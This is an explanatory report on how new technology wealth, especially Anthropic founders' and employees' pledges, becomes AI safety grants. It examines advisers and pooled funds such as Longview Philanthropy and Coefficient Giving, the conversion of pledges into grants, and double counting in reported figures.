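# Advisers and Pooled Funds for Newly Wealthy AI Safety Donors, 2023 to 2026

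## How new technology wealth becomes AI safety grants

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. A few people who grew rich from technology companies fund much of it, and their number began to grow in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth $112 billion at the listing price according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and its employees have pledged billions more. Few organisations specialise in advising such people on AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* named four in March 2026: Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025),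 Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. Do these advisers tell donors to spend quickly, because AI may soon transform the world? How much of the promised money has reached anyone who will do the work?

Speed matters more here than in most philanthropy because many of the donors think transformative AI, roughly AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, is likely within a few years. If they are right, a grant in 2035 may come too late to influence anything. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that a sense of "extreme peril" should push AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier donors, though he also thinks few technology executives have ever managed to give away most of their fortune. David Callahan, founder of the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend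 to give little or nothing in their early years of wealth.

### From shares to a funded project

A pledge is a stated intention to give, which may or may not be legally binding. A grant is money paid or formally committed to an organisation or person that will do the work. To turn a pledge into a grant, a donor has to transfer shares to a charitable vehicle, somebody has to sell them, and somebody has to find a good use for the proceeds and approve it before the money is paid out.

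Pledges can lapse. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's listing documents call the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the amounts, timing and recipients undecided. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced a smaller commitment of $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for funding proposals, that money seems never to have materialised, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

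Donors next transfer their wealth, and US tax law rewards them for giving the shares themselves, because they can deduct the value of the gift and never pay tax on the gain. The usual obstacle is a lockup, a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. Most Anthropic shareholders face a lockup of up to 180 days. The founders face one of up to 365 days, though some of their shares are eligible for release around halfway through. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Donors can give shares before a listing, but doing so is awkward. The Baker Institute's *Do Donor-Advised Funds Need More Regulation?* explains that large charitable sponsors can sell such stock for the donor, while critics worry that nobody can appraise it well and that donors may inflate its value to get a larger deduction.

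Charities may receive nothing even after a donor has transferred shares to a fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its own shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, separate from its founders' and employees' pledges. The fund, a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November according to Canelakes. Anthropic has announced no timetable for distributing any of them.

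Charities pay salaries in cash, so someone has to sell the shares before the money can be spent. While a company is private, staff can usually sell some of their shares through a tender offer, which is a sale the company arranges. Anthropic opened one in February 2026 for up to $6 billion. Transformer mentions reports that buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell, since many employees think the company is worth more than its price. A donor who agrees has a financial reason to wait, even if they also believe the world is short of time. But the share price may fall while they wait. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later, about a tenth lower.

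The donor then needs to know what to fund, and most of these donors have demanding jobs and little experience of giving. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Advisers can help, but their teams are small. Manifund estimates that Longview has the equivalent of 18 full-time staff on AI safety and Coefficient has 75. Both also set minimums, with Longview looking for advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year and Coefficient for funders who give more than $250,000.

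Grant decisions also run late. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026, with decisions due that summer. By 1 November it had announced no winners from either call. Funders can also reverse a decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, a second funder. In October 2026, SFF withdrew one recommendation three days after publishing it because SFF objected to the recipient's public statements.

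Payment can lag far behind approval. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September 2026 and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. Recipients such as the research organisation FAR.AI also count commitments. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), added up "funding commitments" from 2025, and the total may differ from the amount it had received.

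### Who decides

A donor who wants to keep control can use a donor adviser, an organisation that recommends grants but leaves the donor to make the decision and pay the grantee. Longview moves most of its money this way. The drawback is that a busy donor has to read every recommendation before the grant can be made.

A pooled fund removes that wait. Several donors pay in, and a grantmaking team decides the grants, so donors give up their say over individual grants. Longview runs the Frontier AI Fund, and Astralis runs Shared Horizons. The distinction between advisers and pooled funds is not always clear in practice. SFF describes itself as a fund, but its evaluators only recommend grants, and Tallinn and the other funder make the final choice.

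A donor-advised fund (DAF) is a US charitable account that comes with no advice about AI safety. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines it as an account at a charity, the "sponsoring organization", which takes legal control of each contribution while the donor keeps "advisory privileges". The sponsor owns the fund and formally makes the grants, according to *Donor-Advised Funds Regulation* (Leff, 2025). In practice, sponsors nearly always make the grants that donors request, according to *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (Gravelle, 2022), a research briefing for the US Congress.

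Donors to a donor-advised fund (DAF) get their tax deduction when they pay in, which can be long before the money reaches a grantee. They cannot take the money back, but they can decide later which charities to support. No law sets a deadline for paying the money out, whereas a private foundation must distribute 5% of its assets each year. Donors can also combine a DAF with the other two routes by asking its sponsor to pay a grantee that an adviser suggested or to pay into a pooled fund.

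### Measuring conversion

Conversion is the share of pledged or raised money that has become grants by a given date, though it is hard to decide which money to count in the denominator.

Suppose a founder pledges shares worth $100. A year later, the founder has transferred $40 of them to a donor-advised fund (DAF). The lockup has ended on $25 of the $40, so the DAF's sponsor could sell that part, and $10 has gone out in grants. The conversion rate is 10% measured against the pledge, 25% against the amount transferred, and 40% against the amount that could have been spent.

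All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 10% figure shows how much of the pledge has turned into work. The 40% figure is better for judging whether the founder and the advisers were slow, because it leaves out the shares that nobody could sell. A press release could also reach 40% by dividing the $40 transferred by the $100 pledged, but that number doesn't measure grants, since $30 of the $40 is still in the account.

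Share prices also affect conversion. If the price halves after the $10 has gone out, the remaining $90 of the pledge is worth $45 and the whole pledge is worth $55. Conversion rises from 10% to about 18%, even though charities have received no more money.

Advisers more often publish a different number, money moved, which is the total value of the grants they made or influenced. Two advisers can count the same grant. If one adviser sends a donor with $5 million to another adviser's pooled fund, and the fund gives the $5 million to a research group, each adviser can honestly report $5 million moved, and the two reports add up to $10 million.

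The conditions for double counting are common. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) said that Longview and Coefficient had both endorsed the research non-profit and were recommending it to donors in their networks, so a single gift from a donor who had heard from both could be included in both tallies. Funders also fund each other. Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot now makes its own small grants, so any of that money it passes on can be counted once under each name. Gravelle also records a worry that DAF sponsors report transfers to other DAFs as charitable distributions, which could lead to the same money being counted again when it reaches a charity.

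### FTX and the position in 2023

Shortly before the period covered here, AI safety organisations had problems with the last stage, payment. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long supported AI safety. FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion in its first year, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported.

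FTX collapsed that November. The Future Fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November and told grantees in a public statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed. Building a Stronger Future, a related foundation, also stopped paying instalments. ProPublica's leaders told their staff that payments the newsroom expected in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold.

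Grantees also risked losing money they had already received. A bankruptcy estate can try to claw back payments the failed company made before its collapse, in some cases up to two years before. FTX's estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's best-known projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, according to BeInCrypto's *FTX Fallout Continues*. The deadline for new claims against most grantees didn't pass until November 2024, so many of them had to budget for a possible claim for two years.

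Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argued to Transformer that the same would not happen with Anthropic money because, even if the whole AI industry crashed, nobody could claw back gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately. That removes the worst of the FTX risks, but an organisation could still be unable to pay staff it hired in expectation of a second instalment if the donor's shares lost half their value.

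After the Future Fund closed, the field depended on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which gave mainly through Open Philanthropy. The field still depended on it in October 2025, when Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) called Good Ventures its largest funding partner and appealed for new donors, partly to back organisations that Good Ventures was not well placed to support.

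### The scale in 2026

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 gives the best available overview of who was giving. Its editors warn that the figures are "often best guesses". The last column below gives the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser | $409M | $1B | Planned allocation to all catastrophic risks |
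| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit shareholder of OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Estimate from grants still being finalised in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser with its own funds | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page no longer online |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled funding, mainly for Asia and Europe | No figure | $100M | Target for money "mobilized" |
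| SFF | Grant rounds for Tallinn and Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations, open to revision |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several funders | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | $10M | $20M | Estimate; no published total |
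| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation with fast grants | $0 | $11M | Projection from grants up to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor's foundation | No figure | About $10M | €50M spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | Open platform for proposals | $6M | $8M | Projection from gifts up to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Estimate, partly from its predecessor's remaining money |

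The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, and Coefficient's share falls from roughly 72% to 54%. Some money appears twice. For example, the Tactical Opportunities Fund had granted $2.8 million through its Manifund account by 1 November, and Manifund probably also counts that money in the $7 million it reports for itself. Manifund thinks such overlaps barely affect the overall picture, and the ones it names are small beside Coefficient's $1 billion.

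A bigger problem is that the 2025 column mostly records grants, while the 2026 column mostly records plans, targets and recommendations. The apparent threefold rise therefore compares money given with money that people hoped to give. Even $1.85 billion is small beside the founders' $112 billion pledge. At that yearly rate, the pledge would last about sixty years if it all went to AI safety, which the founders have not promised.

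## Longview Philanthropy: advice and funds for major donors

The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise rich people who want to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. Its chief executive is Simran Dhaliwal, a former Goldman Sachs research analyst. Longview concentrates on AI and nuclear weapons. Its grantmakers look for projects worth funding, and its advisers work with the donors who might fund them. At the end of November 2026 its *About* page listed 35 staff besides the founder, with ten in the AI programme, four on nuclear weapons, nine in the advisory team and most of the rest in operations. The AI grantmaking team had two people in early 2025, when Longview opened its services to a wider group of donors.

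### Who gets what

Longview Philanthropy offers its fullest service to people who give more than $1 million a year and may later give far more. Its job advert *Head of Development Operations*, from the winter of 2025–26, describes clients who make "seven-, eight-, and nine-figure gifts". The service ranges from lessons on AI risk to a report on what the donor's grants achieved. It is free, as is everything else Longview offers, according to its June 2025 advert *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*.

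In early 2025, Longview Philanthropy announced a lighter service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It leaves out most of the education, so donors must already understand the case for funding work on AI risk. They get a call with Dhaliwal or an AI programme officer, access to the grantmaking team's top recommendations, and the chance to pay into a private pooled fund, the Frontier AI Fund. Longview also offered to host dinners and talks for groups of these donors. It had already held one event for finance professionals in December 2024 and another for employees of a technology company in February 2025. Group events suit a company whose staff all become rich at about the same time, since nine advisers can't teach each of them individually.

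Until 2026, anyone else could give to the Emerging Challenges Fund, a pooled fund that backed work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview launched it in August 2022 with Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate a share of their income. In November 2025, Longview reported that 2,171 donors had contributed $1.5 million that year, an average of about $690.

Longview has now closed the fund, which granted more than $3.5 million in four years. According to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, the final grant round will include only donations that reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026. Longview says it closed the fund because a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, and it thinks its advantage lies in advising major donors. The fund's size and number of donors support this explanation. The $1.5 million was about 2%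 of the money Longview moved in 2025, and it came from two thousand people who each expected some account of how their donation was spent.

Longview refers small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, but says it has not evaluated that fund in depth. The referral is a little circular, because Giving What We Can planned to put half of that fund's budget into Longview's own Emerging Challenges Fund. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) explained this plan and Giving What We Can's decision to recommend the Emerging Challenges Fund as a top-rated fund. Townsend had seen some of Longview's private papers, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. The evaluation is a useful outside check on Longview's grantmaking, though Giving What We Can was also Longview's partner in the Emerging Challenges Fund, and the evaluation predates the Frontier AI Fund by a year.

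### From first meeting to payment

A new major donor usually starts with education. Longview arranges briefings on AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons policy, and introduces the donor to experts and, at invitation-only events, to other philanthropists. It also introduces clients to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. Three clients have signed it, but Longview has not published how much they have granted since.

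According to its *Grantmaking* page, Longview Philanthropy draws up a long list of projects from its own research and from experts it knows, then investigates the most promising in two stages. In the first, the grantmakers ask what the grant would change, what would happen without it, how good the people are, and how it might fail or do harm. In the second, they try to resolve any remaining questions, agree on a final budget, and write down concrete predictions. Longview recommends a grant only if at least two members of the team think the opportunity is exceptional.

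The donor then receives a written report with the main premises and evidence for the grant, numerical predictions of what it will achieve, and a plan for monitoring it. Longview also includes the best case against each grant and explains why it recommends the grant anyway. This is good practice when clients know less than their adviser, since a donor with a full-time job is unlikely to work out the counter-argument alone.

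Once the donor approves a grant, Longview checks the recipient's governance, confirms that it has registered with the relevant regulator, and asks about any big changes ahead. The donor can pay from a foundation or a donor-advised fund, and Longview helps with the paperwork. Grantees sign a letter confirming that the money has arrived. Longview later checks in with them to compare the results with the predictions, and it investigates again before renewing a grant.

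Longview does not publish how long any of these steps takes. The slowest may well be waiting for the donor to approve, which Longview's pooled funds avoid. Longview can also shorten its own part of the process. *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, its June 2026 job advert, allows for "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted", which sounds much lighter than the two-stage process.

### The Frontier AI Fund

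Longview launched the Frontier AI Fund in the last quarter of 2024. The fund had raised $8.6 million by its announcement in early 2025 and about $9 million by June, according to that month's job advert. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*, a machine-written reference page, later put the totals at $13 million raised and $11.1 million (85%) paid out to 18 organisations.

Longview's own figure for the money raised is higher. According to a June 2026 copy of its *Frontier AI Fund* page, the fund raised $20 million and paid out the same $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. It therefore paid out about 56% of what it raised, and the average recipient got a little over $600,000. The $13 million may be a count from partway through the summer of 2025, but Longview's figure is the better one to use because it covers the same period as the payments.

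Paying out 56% in nine months is probably not slow. If the fund had raised only about $9 million by June and $20 million by September, roughly $11 million arrived in the last few months of the period. That is more than the $8.9 million still unspent in September, so the fund had paid out more than it had raised by June, and the unspent money could all have been new.

The 56% leaves out the time before donors paid in, and a donor may have spent years thinking about giving first. It also doesn't cover the fund after September 2025. By August 2026 Longview Philanthropy had removed both dollar figures from the page, leaving only the number of organisations, and it offers the full report on the fund's spending only to people who might give more than $100,000. The public has had no way to tell whether the fund kept up its pace during the year in which Longview hoped to grow fastest.

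Longview told forum readers in November 2025 that sending reports only to donors lets its private funds support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". Some policy work would suffer if opponents could read the plan. But a prospective donor can't compare the fund with its rivals without first approaching Longview, and outsiders can't check whether the 18 grants were good.

One reader of that post, commenting on the forum, endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but declined to endorse its sister fund, the Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The commenter, who held the view weakly and had not looked closely at the fund, expected it to pay for unfocused research and for recruiting people to study whether today's AIs are conscious. The commenter thought the important question was what kinds of minds will exist in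 huge numbers in the far future. The fund's manager replied that the fund was also aimed at the long-term future, and that broad research and field-building were among the best ways to pursue that goal. Donors to a pooled fund accept the manager's judgment about which grants to make, even though they may share the manager's long-term goal and disagree about which grants serve it.

### Grants on the public record

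Individual grants are easiest to see in the public fund. Longview Philanthropy's 2024 report on the fund lists five new grants totalling about $1.3 million. More than half, $733,000, was emergency support for six civil society organisations in Europe working on the EU's AI Act. The Horizon Institute for Public Service received $150,000 to place technical experts in government, and the Pacific Forum received $50,000 to organise unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese.

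The European grant is the best public example of Longview reacting to events. The word "emergency" suggests that the money had to arrive before some decision or before the groups ran short, and Longview wrote in the same report that its flexibility lets it "move swiftly". In November 2025 it said its grantmakers could act on time-sensitive opportunities "within days". It has not published the dates when these groups asked for money, heard back and were paid, so outsiders cannot confirm the speed.

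Many of Longview's grants did not begin with an application, so there is no application date from which to measure how long they took. Manifund notes that Longview finds most opportunities through its own research and only occasionally invites proposals. In 2025 Longview invited proposals for work on digital sentience and on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls built into AI chips. It has also moved towards what it calls active grantmaking, where staff spot a gap, recruit a founder and fund a new organisation to fill it. This can take far longer than answering an application, but it may be the quickest way to start work on a subject that nobody has applied to study.

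### How much money Longview moves

Longview raised its figure for 2025 several times over the following months. The table gives its main statements. Manifund recorded the last one from a job advert that Longview has since removed. The two entries for spring 2026 come from another Longview job advert, *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*.

| When Longview stated it | Period covered | Money moved |
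|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Since its founding | Over $120M |
| 19 November 2025 | 2025 so far | Over $50M |
| Winter 2025–26 | 2025, "on track" | Over $60M |
| Spring 2026 | 2018 to 2024 | About $100M |
| Spring 2026 | 2025 | Over $70M |
| August 2026 | 2025 | Over $75M |

The figures for 2025 differ but are reasonably consistent, because each is a minimum and a count made in mid-November misses December, when many Americans make their gifts before the tax year ends. The figures cover all of Longview's causes, including nuclear weapons, so the $60 million that Manifund lists for Longview's AI safety giving in 2025 probably includes some money for other causes. Longview has published no total for AI alone in that year.

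Estimates for 2026 are much shakier. In the original version of its bulletin, from the summer of 2026, Manifund noticed that a running total on Longview's website had gone from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. It took the difference as half a year's work and doubled it:

(266 − 89) × 2 = 177 × 2 = 354, or about $350 million for the year.

A single donor could throw this forecast off badly, because Longview has clients who make nine-figure gifts. If one of them gave $100 million in the spring and won't repeat it before the year ends, then the other donors gave $77 million in six months. A better forecast for the year would be $100 million plus twice $77 million, or $254 million.

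A website total can also lag behind actual grants. If Longview had not yet added $30 million of grants from the end of 2025 when Manifund took its starting figure, the true amount for the first half of 2026 would be $147 million, and the forecast would fall to $294 million. Doubling also assumes that the second half of a year resembles the first, which was not the case in 2025. Longview had moved about $100 million by the end of 2024 and over $120 million by June 2025, which suggests roughly $20 million in the first half of the year. Doubling that gives $40 million, but the actual total for 2025 was over $75 million.

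More seriously, the $89 million can't be everything Longview had moved by the end of 2025, because Longview says it moved about $100 million by the end of 2024 and at least $70 million more in 2025. Longterm Wiki lists $89 million as the AI risk portion of a total of more than $140 million. If the $266 million in June covered all causes, Manifund subtracted an AI-only total from an all-cause total. In that case, Longview had moved around $175 million by the start of 2026, moved about $91 million more in the first half, and was on track for about $180 million for the year.

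That is a guess, since it isn't clear which causes the $266 million covered. But it is close to Longview's target for the year, about $200 million, and doesn't require giving to jump fivefold. Manifund has since dropped the $350 million figure and uses the $200 million target. In August 2026 Longview said only that it expected 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

Longview also said in the spring advert that it was on track to be the second-largest AI safety grantmaker in 2026. Manifund's November estimates would put it third, behind Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, though the foundation's $250 million figure is no more certain than Longview's target.

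Longview doesn't publish how much its clients have promised or set aside for charity, so nobody outside Longview can calculate a conversion rate for its advisory work. Donations of $200 million in a year would be an excellent result if its clients had set aside $300 million, but a rather poor one if they had set aside $20 billion.

### Timing and AI timelines

Longview has published very little about when it expects transformative AI or how fast donors should spend as a result. On its grantmaking page, it says AI systems that outperform people at nearly all tasks will probably arrive in "the coming decades". In August 2026, its home page also referred to challenges that could transform the world "in the decades ahead". Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page, which described the public fund, referred to "the next decade" when describing Longview's concern.

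The only forecast with a date is on an older page, Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It cites a 2022 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. A donor who planned around that date would have more than thirty years to give. Many people in AI safety now expect something similar within a few years. Longview's staff may agree, but the older page isn't evidence that they do.

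Longview talks about speed much more when it describes its own work. In its spring 2026 advert, it describes a team "united by the urgency of the problems". In the winter advert, it says it aims "to move quickly, take thoughtful bets", and one of its tests for choosing a cause is whether it can make progress quickly. During 2025 it also worked more with donors who already accept the risks, partly to help them give faster.

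Fast grantmaking does not imply fast spending, however, because an adviser can approve a grant in three days and still tell the client to keep 95% of the fortune for the 2030s. Longview has not published a recommended rate of spending or a date by which a donor should have given everything away. It may well give such advice privately, in briefings or in the fund report that only prospective donors receive. It raised its yearly goal from over $100 million to about $200 million within a few months and hired quickly to meet it, which suggests that it favours spending sooner, but an organisation that believed transformative AI was thirty years away could also want to grow.

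### Who pays for the advice

Longview charges donors nothing, so it relies on other funders to cover its costs, and the FTX Future Fund was an early one. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Longview Philanthropy* lists $15 million from the Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy as of July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed.

Open Philanthropy then became the main known source. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy* page records four grants for operating costs in December 2023, totaling about $4 million. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* page records a further $15.2 million for operating costs. Open Philanthropy later listed that grant at just under $16 million, alongside $595,000 for sharing information about effective giving. Longview doesn't publish its budget, but if each of its roughly 25 staff in early 2026 cost $200,000 a year with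 overheads (a rough assumption), the October 2024 grant alone would cover about three years.

Who funds Longview matters because a donor may come to it for a second opinion. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, already decides more than half of the field's funding. If it also pays for the adviser, new donors may follow its judgement even if nobody gives an instruction. Longview's staff would know which organisations their funder admires, and might hesitate to tell a client that one of them is a poor use of money. New donors could also fund projects that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway, which would free its money for other uses but leave the projects no better off.

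Longview says it looks for gaps left by the largest donors. In its early 2025 announcement, it promised to recommend projects that those donors are unlikely to fund in full, that need a donor of a particular nationality or profile, or that would benefit from more than one backer. It argued that these gaps can make an extra donation several times as valuable as money from existing donors, which is close to Coefficient's own estimate that outside money goes two to five times further. Longview has not published the calculation behind its claim. Its written rule against donors directing or approving its evaluations or choice of causes has no exemption for Open Philanthropy.

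Longview's rule of funding what the largest funder will leave unfunded deals fairly well with the fear that new donors simply replace Open Philanthropy's money. Longview has backed US policy advocacy and digital sentience, which it considered short of funds. The rule does less to prevent shared mistakes, because Longview has to stay in close contact with the largest funder to apply it, and both may wrongly reject the same project. Their joint endorsement of Forethought shows that their recommendations do overlap, though this is compatible with the rule if Coefficient was never going to meet the whole budget. A list of the 18 organisations that the Frontier AI Fund supported, with Coefficient's share of each one's income, would do much to settle how far the two funders overlap.

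Longview is stricter about money from the AI industry and refuses donations from frontier AI companies, their founders and board members, and any foundations those people control. Anthropic's seven founders therefore can't pay into the Frontier AI Fund, although theirs is by far the largest pledge in the field. Longview's rule doesn't mention ordinary employees, whereas Astralis refuses their money too. The rule also doesn't settle whether Longview could advise a founder who then gave directly to grantees, since no donation would pass through Longview.

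Coefficient has paid most of Longview's known running costs, but it now also competes with Longview for clients. On 30 October 2026 Coefficient put Joe Huston in charge of expanding its own advisory practice for major philanthropists.

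## How Open Philanthropy began working for outside donors

Open Philanthropy worked almost entirely for one couple during its first decade. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz took up philanthropy in 2010, when Tuna quit a job in journalism to give away most of the fortune Moskovitz had made at Facebook. They wanted to know where their money would do the most good, though most people advised them to follow their passions. They set up a research project with the charity evaluator GiveWell instead of hiring staff for their foundation, Good Ventures, and the project grew into Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes Open Philanthropy's old role as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

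Tuna says she always hoped other donors would use the research too. In *Update on Partnerships with External Donors* (2018), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, gave two reasons for waiting. Its staff were recommending less each year than the couple eventually wanted to give, so they had few unfunded grants to offer anyone else. They also wanted to improve their methods before promoting them.

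The main exception was criminal justice reform, where the programme officer Chloe Cockburn saw far more good grants than her budget could cover. Other donors, acting on her advice, gave more than a quarter as much as she managed for Open Philanthropy. They mostly wanted her own recommendations and were less interested in Open Philanthropy's whole process. Karnofsky thought criminal justice reform had more projects ready for funding than "nascent" fields such as AI risk.

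### Two pooled funds outside AI

In 2024 Open Philanthropy launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF), a pooled fund to reduce lead poisoning in poorer countries. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* calls it the organisation's "first major foray" into working with funders besides Good Ventures. The idea came from a donor who had worked with Open Philanthropy before and had independently decided to focus on lead. Twelve partners eventually committed more than $125 million. Good Ventures contributed $20 million over four years, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page *LEAF*.

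Money promised to a pooled fund can still take years to reach a grantee. According to Coefficient Giving, LEAF began with $104 million in commitments and planned to allocate it by the end of 2027. Open Philanthropy had also been slow to start working on lead. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre at Stanford University, that her team had identified lead as a possible cause in 2019 but held back, partly to wait for more data. In the interview, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she said she regrets the delay because lead does irreversible harm to children.

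The Abundance and Growth Fund followed in 2025, with more than $120 million to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. Neither fund was for AI safety. They suit donors such as Anna McKelvey, who joined the lead effort. She gives with her husband Jim, a co-founder of the payments company Square. She said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) that the couple give mainly through shared funds because "we don't have to compete for that talent".

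### The new name and the outside money

By early 2025, working with other donors had become a core part of what Open Philanthropy did, but many outsiders still thought of it as Good Ventures under another name. According to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI, and some applicants confused it with the Open Society Foundations. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned all its programmes into funds that outside donors can join.

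Each fund has its own web page, which lists contributors who agree to be named and a selection of grants. These selections replaced a central database, so outsiders may find it harder to add up what Coefficient gives. Donors can support one fund without supporting the others, so a large gift to one cause could push Coefficient's overall spending away from the balance its staff think best. Coefficient says it is comfortable with that.

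According to Coefficient Giving (2025), Open Philanthropy directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $200 million for 2025, about a fifth of everything the organisation directed that year. Both figures are for money moved across all causes.

Coefficient has not published how much of this money went to AI safety. According to the Associated Press interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, outside giving totaled more than $300 million over two years, "mostly" for global health. If "mostly" means more than half, all other causes, including AI safety and farm animals, shared at most about $150 million, or $75 million a year.

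The AI share may have been very small in 2024. Of LEAF's first $104 million, about $84 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. If Open Philanthropy counted all of that in its 2024 total of "over $100 million," only about $16 million, plus any amount above $100 million, was left for all other causes. If it counted the money only as LEAF made grants, more could have gone to AI.

Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 AI safety donors in October 2025, and it aimed its service at people who give at least $250,000 a year. Twenty donors giving that much would give $5 million a year, which is a rough minimum. The published facts are therefore consistent with anything from about $5 million to $75 million a year, too wide a range to tell whether the advice was moving much money to AI safety.

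### Why AI donors mostly get advice

Karnofsky had expected to seek other donors once Open Philanthropy had more good grants than Good Ventures could fund. Instead, Coefficient later had more money for AI safety than its grantmakers could give away. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient hiring post from May 2026, warned that hiring one fewer grantmaker would usually mean millions of dollars "just sit in an account for another year". New donors could still help, because some grantees need money from somebody other than Good Ventures.

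Unlike its work on lead poisoning, Open Philanthropy's AI work typically meant advising donors on their own giving instead of creating central pooled funds, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published that October under the name Open Philanthropy. A mosquito net works equally well whoever paid for it, but a legislator may ask who funds a think tank. Open Philanthropy thought that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from recognisably European ones.

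The renaming a month later seemed to suggest the opposite, since AI safety became a fund like every other area, called Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving said each fund would seek to pool money from several donors. But it kept its custom lists of grants for donors who want to decide for themselves, and for areas where it thinks a variety of funders is especially important. AI policy is an obvious example.

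There seems to be no public figure for outside money in the AI fund, and no public terms specific to the fund. The hiring post suggests that most outside donors still gave separately. It forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from "dozens" of other AI safety funders whom Coefficient was "advising", some with billions to give.

A donor who pays into the fund loses some of the advantage of being a separate funder. A think tank that wants no more than half its budget from one source may well count a grant from Coefficient's fund as Coefficient's money, whoever paid in, and its political opponents certainly could. A direct grant from the donor would probably help that think tank more.

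### What the service includes

Coefficient charges nothing for its advice. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the Associated Press that there is no firm minimum, despite the $250,000 threshold. Liz Givens, its director of partnerships, described typical clients as individuals with big plans who don't necessarily want to build a foundation or a large team.

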